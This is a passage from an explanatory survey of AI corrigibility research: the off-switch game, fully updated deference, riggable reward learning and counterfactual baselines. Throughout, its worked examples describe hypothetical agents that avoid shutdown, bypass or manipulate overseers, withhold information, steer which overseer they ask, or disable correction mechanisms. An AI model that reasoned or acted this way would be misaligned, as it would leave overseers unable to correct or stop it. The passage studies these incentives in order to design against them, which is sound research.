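where π is the probability that the overseer allows the action, π′ is how fast that probability rises with the action's value, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. The first is what it gains because she doesn't, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. Their example of a negative Δ is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is nearly certain what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge, so it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch.

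Designers could make a robot defer more by making it less certain than its evidence warrants, but it would then be less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) finds a similar tradeoff. When people give imperfect orders, a robot that works out their underlying preferences can always do better for them than one that follows the orders literally.

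A small chance of a misleading answer can stop a confident agent from asking. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for a customer. It thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once has an expected value of 40, and asking first has 40.5 if her answer is reliable. If there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer misleads it, the assistant books without asking. It might mishear her, or she might be lying or deceiving herself about what she wants.

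The assistant would still be willing to hear Alice's answer if it were free to ignore it. Neth uses this to distinguish deference from learning, since an agent that defers must also follow the answer. At an error rate of 2%, the assistant would book the hotel whatever Alice said.

Neth accepts that an agent with a reasonable prior (the probabilities it assigns before it has any evidence) shouldn't defer to people who are often wrong. But the off-switch game was supposed to free designers from having to describe human preferences correctly, and writing down a correct prior over those preferences is presumably just as hard.

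Neth also doubts that every agent would value learning. Agents that give extra weight to the worst case sometimes avoid evidence because it might mislead them. An agent may also turn down free information if it isn't certain that it will update its beliefs correctly, and exact updating is too hard to compute for any realistic agent to be certain of that. Neth grants that nothing in current AI architectures obviously corresponds to these decision rules. The argument challenges the guarantee that an agent will defer, and is compatible with agents that defer most of the time.

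### Errors in the agent's design

A mistake by the programmers can make a shutdown request uninformative. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example using cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the family of models that includes the off-switch game. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on a preference that only the human knows. There is also a 10% chance that the programmers have made a sign error, which would make the robot score the bad case as +54.

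The faulty robot rates the risky action above the safe one whatever the human prefers. It can learn from her orders only which of two good cases it is in, so an order to shut down gives it no reason to stop. The sign error and the bad case coincide 5% of the time, which lowers the human's expected payoff by 2.5. The most she can get is 2, so her expected payoff is negative whatever orders she gives.

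Carey then supposes that the programmers hard-code obedience to shutdown orders. The human can now ask for the safe action and shut the robot down if it does anything else, which gives an expected value of 0.9. But the faulty robot avoids the situation in which she could give the order if it can, and persuading her not to give the order would work equally well.

### The "fully updated deference" objection

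Even an agent with no such bug may stop deferring once it has learned enough. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, makes this objection. According to Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), the entry is a response by MIRI, Yudkowsky's organisation, to the research programme of CHAI, Russell's group at Berkeley.

In Arbital's example, an agent considers three possible utility functions and is starting to favour one of them when it sees its programmers approach the shutdown button. It concludes that its favourite is wrong and gives each of the other two a probability of 50%. No outcome is close to optimal under both. Suppose the agent's best compromise scores 4 under either function, while the programmers, who know which function is correct, would achieve 6 by themselves after a shutdown. The agent then prefers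 to shut down.

The agent can also avoid shutdown, study people until it knows which function is correct, and then maximise that function itself. If it is better at this than the programmers and would achieve 9 points, it prefers this option to shutting down, from which it expects 6. An agent that could not disable its button would give up anything less than 3 points to persuade the programmers to wait. It could persuade them honestly, by telling them that it is still learning.

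Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model excludes this possibility because the overseer's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had other sources, they write, it might have an incentive to disable its off switch, learn what it can and then decide. Arbital also discusses an agent that believes it cannot learn any more by watching people. But an agent has reason to defer only if it believes people's behaviour reflects the correct utility function, and in that case it can learn from their behaviour.

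Once an agent has learned everything it can, it averages over its remaining uncertainty and acts as if it had a single fixed utility function. Its overseers have little need to stop it if that function matches what they want, but otherwise the agent has the usual incentive to prevent them from stopping it. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. It would take advice on the colour but ignore objections to making paperclips.

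The strength of the objection therefore depends on the prior. Arbital grants that it would be safe to let an agent improve itself if its prior reliably led it to people's true values. But designers want a shutdown button mainly in case they have got something like the prior wrong, and uncertainty within a wrong prior doesn't protect them from that mistake.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

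The original game gives the human all the relevant information. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues let the human and the AI each see only part of the situation. The two players still share a payoff, and the AI still chooses between acting, waiting for the human and switching itself off.

In one example, an AI has written code to delete some files. The human's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The code is of a legacy or a modern type, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it has these payoffs:

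| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the human's best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average payoff rises to 1.75, the highest they can achieve, if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The AI then bypasses the human half of the time, even though she is perfectly rational and its goals are identical to hers.

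Giving the human more information seems an obvious remedy, but it can make the AI defer less. Garber and colleagues show this with a variant that has three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, she allows the code on version 2.0 but refuses it on 1.0 and 1.1, because it does harm on average across those two versions. The AI always waits for her decision, and the average payoff is 1. If she sees the whole number, she also allows the code on version 1.1, where it does some good on average but does harm if it is type A. With type A code, the average payoff from waiting is now only 1/3, compared with 2/3 from running it at once. The AI therefore runs type A code without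 asking and waits only with type B. The average payoff rises to 4/3, so the human is better off even though the AI consults her less.

Communication doesn't reliably restore deference either. If the AI can tell the human everything it has observed, at least one optimal policy has it always defer, but a channel too narrow for that can make it defer less than it would with no channel. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent of this kind never keeps running when a vigilant overseer, one who requests shutdown whenever continuing is worse, would have stopped it. Their proof requires, among other conditions, that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows what she has observed. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead adapts Garber and colleagues' game by giving the agent a small set of separate reward functions designed to guarantee corrigibility.

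Garber and colleagues argue that it matters whether the AI defers to the human even when bypassing her raises the payoff, because the model's payoff may leave out some of what she cares about.

An AI that shares the human's goals can also have reason to control what she sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) describes three such incentives. In one, an assistant may hide software versions that it knows won't work on the user's system, so that she picks one that will. This incentive disappears if the assistant can tell her which versions work. In another, the assistant may make a choice between two similar computers look like a choice between two different kinds, to learn which kind she prefers for later jobs. It has no need to do this if she can tell it her preferences.

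The third incentive comes from human error. A user must choose between two settings for a command. One is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7. She would learn which is better and by how much from a long manual, but only which is better from a short summary. She is more likely to choose wrongly when she knows the difference is small. Under a standard model of such errors, she gets about 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, so the assistant withholds the manual.

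None of these examples involves shutdown, but an assistant could reason the same way about a report on its own conduct. If its overseers tend to misjudge detailed reports, it could serve their interests, as it understands them, by leaving details out. Emmons and colleagues call this interference rather than deception because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world, though overseers who don't know the policy could be misled.

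### A request as a warning

Thorstad answers pessimists about shutdown with the idea that requests carry information. Thornley's first theorem predicts that an agent that prefers to keep running will try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed. Thorstad objects that this describes an agent nobody has yet asked to stop. He compares it to a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk. The dog prefers to eat it until its owner says to drop it, and then prefers to drop it.

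Thorstad gives two reasons why a shutdown request could change what an agent prefers. First, the request is a credible sign that continuing to operate may end in catastrophe, so an agent that cares about outcomes should raise its estimate of that risk. Second, an agent that cares about respecting human preferences will see a difference between avoiding shutdown before anyone has asked for it and avoiding it afterwards. He argues that pessimists would have to show that future agents will be badly confused about human preferences, or largely indifferent to them, to reject both reasons.

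This example illustrates the first reason with invented numbers. Suppose running is normally worth 10 to an agent, shutdown 0 and a catastrophe −1,000, and the agent puts the probability of catastrophe at one in a thousand. Running then has an expected value of about 9. Suppose also that overseers request shutdown in 80% of the cases that would end in catastrophe and 4% of the rest. A request raises the probability of catastrophe to about 2% and lowers the expected value of running to about −10, so the agent prefers to stop.

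Thorstad drops the rule against causing shutdown requests because encouraging a request may avert a catastrophe. For example, an agent that reports a dangerous fault in itself makes a request more likely, and a strict rule would discourage the report. Without the rule, an agent that frightens its overseers into an unnecessary shutdown violates only the requirement to pursue its other goals competently.

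The argument starts after someone has requested a shutdown, and Thorstad treats manipulation as outside his scope. An agent could still act earlier to prevent the request. Whether that would benefit the agent depends on why it would obey a shutdown request.

An agent that obeys shutdown requests because they are good evidence has reason to want them. With the numbers above, the agent gets an expected value of about 9.4 if it leaves its overseers alone and stops when they ask, compared with 9.0 if it persuades them never to ask. It would still gain by preventing only the false alarms, if it could tell which requests those were.

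Now suppose the overseers also request shutdown in 10% of the harmless cases. A request is then weaker evidence of harm, and continuing to run after one still has an expected value of about 2. An agent that went only by the evidence would keep running. An agent that stops anyway, out of respect for its overseers, has an expected value of about 8.8 if it leaves them alone and 9.0 if it persuades them beforehand never to request shutdown, so it has an incentive to influence them.

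So the evidence argument covers early influence, but only for an agent that expects its overseers' requests to be reliable enough to act on. The agent judges this using its own probabilities, so if it put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten thousand, it would gain by suppressing requests even from the more careful overseers.

Caring about people doesn't remove the incentive either. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) considers an agent that wants humanity to do well, regards that goal as settled and sees no value in being corrected. Such an agent would not destroy humanity, but it could gain by making its overseers less likely to overrule it. If it adds up everyone's welfare, harm to a few overseers barely changes the total. If ten overseers in a population of a million equally well-off people lost all their welfare when the agent took control of them, the total would fall by only 0.001%,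 and the agent would accept this for any larger improvement elsewhere. Clark finds that the incentive can reverse for an agent that is uncertain about its goal, under conditions like those of the off-switch game, because it then has something to lose by silencing the people who could correct it.

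## When an agent can steer what it learns about its overseers' wishes (2017–2021)

In the off-switch game, nothing the robot does can change what its overseer values, so it can gain by asking her but not by steering her answer. An agent that learns its goal from people while it acts can often gain by steering their answers too. It has an incentive to get whichever answer would leave it with an easier goal. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two conditions on how such an agent learns and proves what can go wrong without them.

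### Learning as a rule from histories to goals

The agent takes an action, observes something, takes another action, and so on for a fixed number of steps. The complete record of actions and observations is a history, h. A reward function, R, gives every complete history a score. A learning process is any rule that turns a complete history into probabilities over reward functions:

P(R | h)

For example, if the history includes an overseer's instruction to stop, the rule might give probability 1 to a reward function that gives reward only for shutting down. A rule based on the overseers' wishes becomes a learning process of this kind when their answer determines which reward function the agent maximises.

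The agent knows the rule and chooses the policy with the highest expected score. The rule assigns reward functions to each history, and those functions determine that history's score. A policy can therefore score well by achieving a lot under a given goal or by making an easy goal more likely.

The definition is deliberately broad and covers rules that few people would call learning. In *Learning and manipulating learning*, a 2020 post explaining the paper, Armstrong describes a coin lying on a rock. An agent thinks heads and tails are equally likely, and will update when it looks at the coin in an hour. If the agent's goal depends on which side is showing, it can choose its goal by turning the coin over before it looks, even though the process seems like an ordinary case of revising a prior on evidence.

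### Uninfluenceable and unriggable processes

In a 2017 post, *uninfluenceable agents*, Armstrong wrote that if nobody could influence a learning process, its result would depend only on some fact about the outside world that the agent doesn't control.

The 2020 paper makes this precise. An environment, μ, gives the probability of each observation after any history and action. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, but has a prior over the possibilities. Its learning process is uninfluenceable if there is some rule P(R | μ), from environments to reward functions, such that for every reward function and every complete history

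P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

Σ_μ means a sum over all environments. The environment determines which goal is right, or at least how likely each goal is to be right, and the history matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in.

A process is unriggable if the agent's choice of policy makes no difference to the reward function it expects to end up with on average. To average two reward functions, we average the scores they give to each history, so an even mix of one that scores a history at 10 and one that scores it at 1 gives it 5.5. Let R̄(h) be the average of all the reward functions, weighted by P(R | h). The process is unriggable if, for every partial history g that the agent might have seen so far, the sum

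Σ_h P(h | g, π) × R̄(h)

is the same for every policy π. Otherwise it is riggable.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. To see why, take the probability that the agent expects to end up giving to some reward function R, and substitute the definition of uninfluenceable:

Σ_h P(h | g, π) × P(R | h)

= Σ_μ P(R | μ) × Σ_h P(h | g, π) × P(μ | h)

= Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | g)

The last step holds because, under Bayesian updating, an agent's present probability for μ equals the average of the probabilities it expects to have later. An agent can choose how informative an experiment to run, but it can't choose one that it expects to push its beliefs in a particular direction. The policy π doesn't appear in the last line, so the agent cannot change the expected probability of any reward function, and therefore cannot change their average.

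### Asking a parent, or an overseer

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a child who is choosing between two careers. The child asks one parent, and that parent's answer settles the matter. Banking is the easier goal and brings a reward of 10, while medicine brings 1. The learning process is always the same, but its properties depend on what the child believes about its parents:

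| The child's prior | Expected reward from asking mother | Expected reward from asking father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother will say banker and father will say doctor | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

If the parents agree, there is a fact about which career is right, and the child learns it by asking either of them. But if the child knows that they disagree and what each will say, it learns nothing by asking and chooses the career by choosing which parent to ask.

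When all four combinations of answers are equally likely, the child has a 50% chance of hearing "banker" whichever parent it asks, so it cannot shift the odds by choosing whom to ask. But no fact about the environment settles which career is right. In one possible environment, the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", it becomes certain of banking while this environment is still possible, so banking would have to be the right goal in it. If the child instead asks the father and hears "doctor", medicine would have to be the right goal in the same environment, so no rule that assigns one goal to each environment can fit both cases.

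In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey suggests that an uninfluenceable process is like a medical treatment that has no effect on any patient, and an unriggable one is like a treatment that has no effect on average. For example, asking the mother instead of the father changes the child's career whenever the parents disagree, but changes in opposite directions cancel out.

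The same table applies if the child is replaced by an AI that must ask either its day overseer or its night overseer whether it should continue. If the answer is "continue", its goal is to keep working, which will score 10. If the answer is "stop", its goal is to shut down cleanly, which will score 1. The AI would probably know something about the two overseers without being sure what either would say. Suppose the day overseer would say "continue" with probability 0.7 and the night overseer with probability 0.4. Asking by day has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 7.3, and asking by night has an expected value of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6. The AI would therefore give up anything less than 2.7 points to ask the day overseer. It can do this without lying to either overseer, and it will still follow the answer it gets.

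Persuasion rigs the process in the same way. In the first worked example, the agent lowered the probability of a shutdown request from 0.4 to 0.1. If the request determines the agent's goal, lowering that probability changes what the agent expects to learn.

Whether a learning process is riggable also depends on what the agent can do. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that guards the secret parts of an internet forum. The bot is rewarded for granting access to users who are entitled to it, and it checks whether they are entitled by asking for a password. If the bot can only request and receive passwords, its learning process is uninfluenceable. If it can also send users other messages, it has an incentive to tell them the password and then ask them for it, even though the rule by which it learns is the same. An AI that asks its overseers what they want could likewise gain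 by suggesting the answer in its question.

### Why an unriggable process can still go wrong

An agent with an unriggable process can't make its favourite goal more likely on average, but it may be able to choose in which situations it gets each goal. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent about to play chess. A fair coin toss determines whether it plays white, with the goal that white wins, or black, with the goal that white doesn't win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two goals without swapping the sides. It would then play white with the goal that white doesn't win, or black with the goal that white does.

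Each goal has a probability of 0.5 whether or not the agent makes the swap, so the process is unriggable. But losing a competitive game on purpose is much easier than winning one. If the agent wins 40% of its games when it tries to win and loses 99% when it tries to lose, and we ignore draws, the swap raises its expected score from 0.40 to 0.99 while reversing what the coin was supposed to teach it.

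The same thing can happen with a shutdown request. Suppose an AI's work is equally likely to turn out well, when continuing scores 15, or badly, when continuing scores 5. Shutting down cleanly always scores 1. The overseers dislike what the AI counts as success, so they plan to stop it in the good cases and let it run in the bad ones, which gives it an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3. Before it knows how the work will turn out, the AI could set up its reports so that good cases look like bad ones to the overseers and bad cases look like good ones. They would then stop it in the bad cases and let it run in the good ones, raising its expected value to 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 1 = 8. The overseers would request shutdown as often as before, so checking how often they do so would not reveal the problem.

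Another problem, which motivated Armstrong's 2017 definition, is that an agent may settle its goal at random when real learning is slow. Suppose an AI thinks its overseers are equally likely to say "continue" and "stop", but that it will lose a point by waiting for them to decide. If its learning process lets it toss a fair coin and treat the result as their answer, it expects 5.5 points from tossing the coin and 4.5 from waiting. Tossing the coin makes the overseers' wishes irrelevant, even though it doesn't push the result towards "continue".

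Processes that are unriggable but influenceable are also fragile, as Armstrong explains in a 2021 post, *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*. They rely on a coincidence, since the child must think it just as likely that only its mother favours banking as that only its father does. If the child finds its mother's diary and becomes 90% sure that she will say "banker", asking her is worth 9.1 while asking its father is still worth 5.5, so it can now rig the process. Strictly, a process in which the child might find such a diary was never unriggable, because the condition has to hold after every partial history. An AI that works with its overseers every day will keep coming across such information.

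### The partial converse

Conversely, Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, usually with a different set of possible environments (Theorem 4). The counterpart gives every observation the same probability as the original and every complete history the same average reward function. These probabilities and averages determine the agent's expected score, so the best policies are the same under both processes.

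The theorem leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged, so it does not show that unriggable processes are safe. In the chess example, we can construct the counterpart by imagining a world that fixes the agent's goal in advance. If the goal is a white win, the agent plays white without the swap and black with it. The agent cannot influence this goal, and the swap only determines which side it plays, but it still makes the swap and tries to lose.

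The facts in the counterpart can also be strange. Armstrong's post adds a ghost to the story of the child. After the child chooses a parent, the ghost possesses that parent and gives its own opinion. The child sees the same answers with the same probabilities as before, but each answer now reveals a single fact, the ghost's opinion. Finding the ghost's diary would change the child's expectations about both parents equally, so the process remains unriggable.

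A counterpart without a ghost needs stranger goals. In the paper's version, the correct goal when both parents favour banking is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half of the doctor's. When they disagree, it is half of each. A child who hears "banker" from its mother thinks both cases are equally likely, so the average of their goals is the banker's reward. But neither parent proposed either of these combined goals. According to *Learning and manipulating learning*, the converse may even require impossible environments.

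So even when an agent's learning is unriggable and the theorem applies, designers still need to know that the facts it learns about are facts about what people want. Otherwise, the learning may not be sound.

### Giving up reward under every goal

An agent with a riggable learning process may choose a policy that is worse than an available alternative under every goal it could end up with. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with the earlier example of the child who knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father will say "doctor", adding a penalty of 1 for asking the mother.

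| | Ask mother | Ask father |
|---|---|---|
| Score under the banker's reward function | 9 | 10 |
| Score under the doctor's reward function | 0 | 1 |
| Reward function the child ends up with | Banker's | Doctor's |
| Score the child receives | 9 | 1 |

Asking the father scores one point higher under either reward function. The child asks the mother anyway, giving up that point to be judged by the easier standard, because it compares the 9 points it would get by asking her with the 1 point it would get by asking the father.

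In the paper's terms, one policy sacrifices reward with certainty to a second if, under every reward function the agent might learn, the first policy's best possible result is worse than the second's worst. Proposition 6 states that the best policy for an unriggable process never does this. The proof uses a threshold between those two results for each reward function. An agent with an unriggable process can't change its average reward function, so the average threshold is the same for both policies. The second policy always scores above the threshold and the first always scores below it, so the first cannot have the higher expected score.

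By Theorem 7, a process is riggable if and only if someone could relabel its reward functions so that the best policy sacrifices reward with certainty. Relabelling changes what the goals reward but keeps the rule that links histories to goals. An agent with a riggable process may still sacrifice nothing, as the child does when there is no penalty for asking the mother. But designers who leave a process riggable are relying on its particular rewards to keep the agent from making that sacrifice.

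An AI in this position might spend resources on persuading its overseers, even though those resources would have been useful under both "continue" and "stop". Its behaviour would still be consistent, because any learning process can be collapsed into a single reward function over histories, which the agent maximises. Armstrong and colleagues note that nobody can tell from the collapsed function whether the process behind it was riggable. The waste is visible only when the agent's behaviour is compared with the goals it was supposed to be learning about.

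A riggable process can also give an agent a reason not to ask, as the paper's simulations show. *Learning and manipulating learning* illustrates this with the puzzle of two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. An AI wants to find out whether humans prefer cake or death. An apparently careful method is to work out which guard is honest and, once certain, ask that guard and accept the answer. Suppose the AI is nearly certain that the red guard is honest and will say "cake", but death is easier to provide. The AI then gains by never becoming certain, because it would then have to ask and accept the answer. It could also use the delay to take control of the honest guard and force the answer "death".

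A cruder method is to immediately ask a randomly chosen guard and accept the answer. Armstrong counts this as proper learning, because the answer rules out half the possibilities and the AI has no chance to interfere. But the AI may well learn the wrong thing, since the guard could be the liar.

Shutdown rules can easily have the same flaw as the careful method. If designers tell an AI to stop as soon as it has verified that a request is genuine and well informed, an AI that would rather continue has an incentive to prolong the verification or influence the overseers before finishing it. A rule that the AI must obey the first request from anyone on a list is cruder, but harder to exploit by delay.

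### What an uninfluenceable process leaves open

The robot in the off-switch game has an uninfluenceable learning process, because its overseer's values are a fact about its environment. Such an agent can still gain by learning those values sooner, so it might press its overseer for answers they would rather not give.

Holtman raises a more basic objection in a comment on Armstrong's post. Suppose the learning process always settles on the same reward function, one that measures how much the agent's human teacher smiles. The process is unriggable because the agent cannot influence which goal it has, but the agent still has a strong incentive to give the teacher drugs that cause smiling. Likewise, an AI whose fixed goal is to have satisfied overseers gains a great deal by changing its overseers. Unriggability removes the incentive to influence people in order to get a different goal, but not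 incentives that come from the goal itself. Holtman suggests adding constraints that treat the teacher's state of mind separately from the rest of the environment.

### Correction while the agent is running

Armstrong and colleagues end by remarking that if people can modify a learning process at run time, it will almost certainly be riggable. This creates a difficulty for shutdown. They do not prove the claim, but the reason for it is fairly clear. People decide whether to modify an agent's goals partly by watching what it does, so its behavior affects their modifications and, through them, the reward function it can expect to have.

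An uninfluenceable process avoids this if its designers decide beforehand how every possible observation should affect the agent's goal. Armstrong and colleagues point out that this is a lot to settle in advance. Even a rule as simple as "ask a parent" needs definitions of "ask" and "parent" that the agent can apply to the real world.

Overseers want to be able to stop an AI mainly because its designers may have made unforeseen mistakes. If the AI's rule for interpreting complaints is fixed and wrongly treats most of them as noise, complaining won't correct it. If the overseers can change the rule, the AI has an incentive to influence how they change it. It is hard to protect the AI's goals from its own influence while leaving them open to correction.

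Holtman describes the same risk for agents that accept amendments to their instructions. Such an agent has an incentive to talk people into amendments that remove obstacles to a higher score. The danger is greatest when an amendment can change how willing the agent is to accept further amendments, since one bad decision could then prevent people from reversing it. Holtman suggests giving learning agents a separate emergency stop as an extra safeguard.

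Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether some compromise could be "almost unriggable" and easier to modify. The example of the two overseers suggests what this would require. "Continue" is worth 9 points more than "stop", so an AI that can raise the probability of "continue" by 5 percentage points gains 0.45 points. It has no incentive to try if it would lose more than that in the attempt. The gain would exceed the loss if the AI became persuasive enough or the stakes rose enough.

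### Resisting correction and steering it

Designers might hope that an agent would resist correction less if its overseers were willing to correct it in many different ways. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2021 that it would, but that it would also have more reason to manipulate them. *Does broad corrigibility imply VNM-incoherence?* contains his exchange with other researchers about the argument. (VNM stands for von Neumann and Morgenstern, who gave the standard axioms for maximising expected utility.)

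Turner's agent gets a reward that depends on whether it is at A, B or C after ten steps. If it leaves the correction mechanism on, people will correct it and it will go to A. It can also disable the mechanism at the start and then go to whichever place it prefers. The agent accepts correction only if A is already its favourite. If it ranks the three places in a random order, the chance of this is one in three, and with more places the chance is lower. Turner concludes in the discussion that people can only redirect such an agent to a place it already favoured.

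This assumes that people always make the same correction. If the correction depends on what they see, the agent may be able to get them to send it to the place it values most. Suppose A is worth 2 points to the agent, B 5 and C 10, and the agent loses 1 point if it disables the correction mechanism. If people will always send it to A, it gets 2 by accepting correction and 9 by disabling the mechanism and going to C, so it disables the mechanism. Now suppose people might send it to any of the three, and the agent can get them to choose C by giving up half a point. It then gets 9.5 by manipulating them and leaving the mechanism alone, so it does that instead. Someone testing whether the agent resists correction would conclude that it had become safer.

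One commenter replied that compensating the agent for being corrected, as in utility indifference, would solve the problem in this small world. Turner answered that manipulation would still be "weakly optimal", meaning the agent would score as much by manipulating people as by leaving them alone. The compensated agent faced the same tie when persuasion did not lower its score.

In 2023 Turner added a note saying that his technical claims were correct but practically irrelevant to alignment. He had treated reward functions as goals, but in real training a reward usually adjusts the network's behaviour and need not become a goal the network pursues. A similar caution applies to the theorems of Armstrong and colleagues, which describe agents that choose the best possible policy for a learned reward. The theorems show what such an agent would gain, but not whether training produces one.

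### Scoring actions as if the agent could refuse

A later proposal, Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), tries to keep an agent open to correction without giving it a reason to steer its overseers. It starts with almost any goal and lets the agent refuse updates, such as a new goal or a shutdown, without penalty. An agent with this option has no reason to give anything up to prevent updates in another way. The proposal then changes the goal so that the reward for each action is what the agent predicts it would have achieved under the original goal if it had refused updates, plus a small bonus for accepting them. The agent receives this reward when it chooses the action and doesn't consider later rewards.

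In the first worked example, an agent that refuses to stop would get 10 by working and 9 by persuading. Under the new goal, an agent that accepts shutdown gets 10 plus the bonus if it works and 9 plus the bonus if it persuades, so it works. The content of a correction doesn't affect these numbers, so the agent has no reason to steer people towards any particular correction. It also lacks the compensated agent's incentive to make its overseers ignore how well the work turns out, because its reward is calculated as if it refused to stop in good and bad cases alike, rather than from only the cases in which nobody asks it to stop.

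Hudson proves that, under certain conditions, the new goal makes the agent accept updates without performing worse. One condition is that the original goal doesn't include preserving itself for its own sake. The agent may still prevent updates if it loses nothing by doing so, so Hudson advises designers to make sure that it always loses something by disrupting them. The transformation also preserves any other reasons the original goal gives the agent to influence people. Hudson relies on the original goal to motivate the agent to keep the overseers well enough informed to know when they should ask for a shutdown.

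## Asking what overseers would have wanted without the AI's influence (2017–2021)

An uninfluenceable learning process must learn about a fact that the agent cannot change. One such fact is what overseers would have asked for if the agent had not influenced them, though perhaps nobody will ever observe it. What they will ask for tomorrow does not qualify, because the agent can influence them before then.

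Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with an envelope. If an agent's goal is whatever reward function somebody put in the envelope an hour ago, it can only find out what that function was. If its goal is whatever reward function the envelope will contain in an hour, it can put in an easy one. If its goal is whatever reward function the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, it can still put in its own, but it gains nothing, because that function isn't evidence of what people would have written without the agent.

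### Fixing a baseline policy

The same trick makes any learning process uninfluenceable. Designers choose a baseline policy, π₀, which is the conduct they imagine for the agent, such as doing nothing. For each environment μ, they take the histories that would have followed from the baseline policy and apply the original learning rule to them:

P₀(R | μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) × P(R | h)

The sum runs over complete histories and doesn't include the agent's real policy, so the environment alone now determines how likely each goal is to be right. The agent uses its real history only as evidence about which environment it is in, as the definition of an uninfluenceable process requires.

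If the baseline is for the child choosing a career to ask its mother, its goal is whatever she would say. Asking its father instead no longer changes the goal.

If the baseline in the first worked example is that the agent simply works, the overseers would have asked it to stop with probability 0.4, and persuading them doesn't change that probability. If the agent can still work out what they would have said, persuading them has an expected value of 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 0 = 5.4, compared with 6 for working. The agent therefore no longer gains by persuading them, however persuasive it becomes.

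The baseline can be a policy that nobody would want the agent to follow. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot that is supposed to give wristbands to adults at the door of a concert and later serves drinks at the bar. Half of the customers are old enough to drink, and the robot judges a customer's age correctly two times out of three. It loses a point each time it checks an ID. A human checks 1% of the customers whose ID the robot didn't check, and the robot loses a point if it made the wrong decision. At the bar, it gains a point for serving someone with a wristband and loses one for serving someone without. The robot gives everybody a wristband, because a near-certain point at the bar outweighs a small risk of a penalty at the door.

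The designers can instead make the reward for each drink depend on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had checked every ID. Serving someone who looks old enough then earns 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 of a point on average, and serving someone who looks too young loses 1/3 of a point. So the robot gives wristbands and drinks only to people who look old enough, and it never checks an ID because that would lose it a whole point. The change removes its reason to hand out false wristbands, but a third of the people it serves are still under age because it judges age by appearance.

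### The two parents in a gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues tested the method on the story of the child and its parents, which they turned into a 4 × 3 grid. The father is one square west of the agent and the mother is two squares east. Money lies just to the north and a stethoscope just to the south. Reaching the money is worth 10 under the banker's reward function, reaching the stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor's, and each move subtracts 0.1 under both.

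A standard agent takes its goal from the first parent it visits. Until then, its goal is an even mix of the two reward functions. The counterfactual agent's baseline is to walk straight to the mother, so its goal is whatever she would say. Both agents learned by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates how much reward each action leads to, and the researchers ran each set-up 1,000 times. They scored both agents by the mother's answer:

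| What the agent believes about the parents | Standard agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker and father will say doctor | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, and either career is equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent knows what its mother will say but has to visit her anyway, because only her answer makes banking its goal. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money and takes four fewer moves.

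In the second case, the standard agent asks neither parent. Until it asks, it values the money at half of 10, so it expects 4.9 from taking the money at once. Under the doctor's reward function, which it knows either parent would have given it, taking the money earns only −0.1. An AI could similarly keep running by not consulting overseers who it knows would tell it to stop.

When all four combinations are equally likely, the standard agent asks the father because he is nearer. It gets 5.2 by its own reckoning, slightly more than the counterfactual agent's 5.0. But the parents disagree half the time, and then it pursues the wrong goal by the mother's standard.

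That standard comes from the baseline, so the experiment scores both agents by the counterfactual agent's definition of success. If the father's answer were the right one, the standard agent would score 5.2 in the third case and the counterfactual agent 2.25. The first two results are stronger evidence, because the standard agent wastes moves or avoids a question even though it already knows the answer. The agents also know the exact probability of each combination of answers, which a real system would have to estimate.

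### The incentive to learn more

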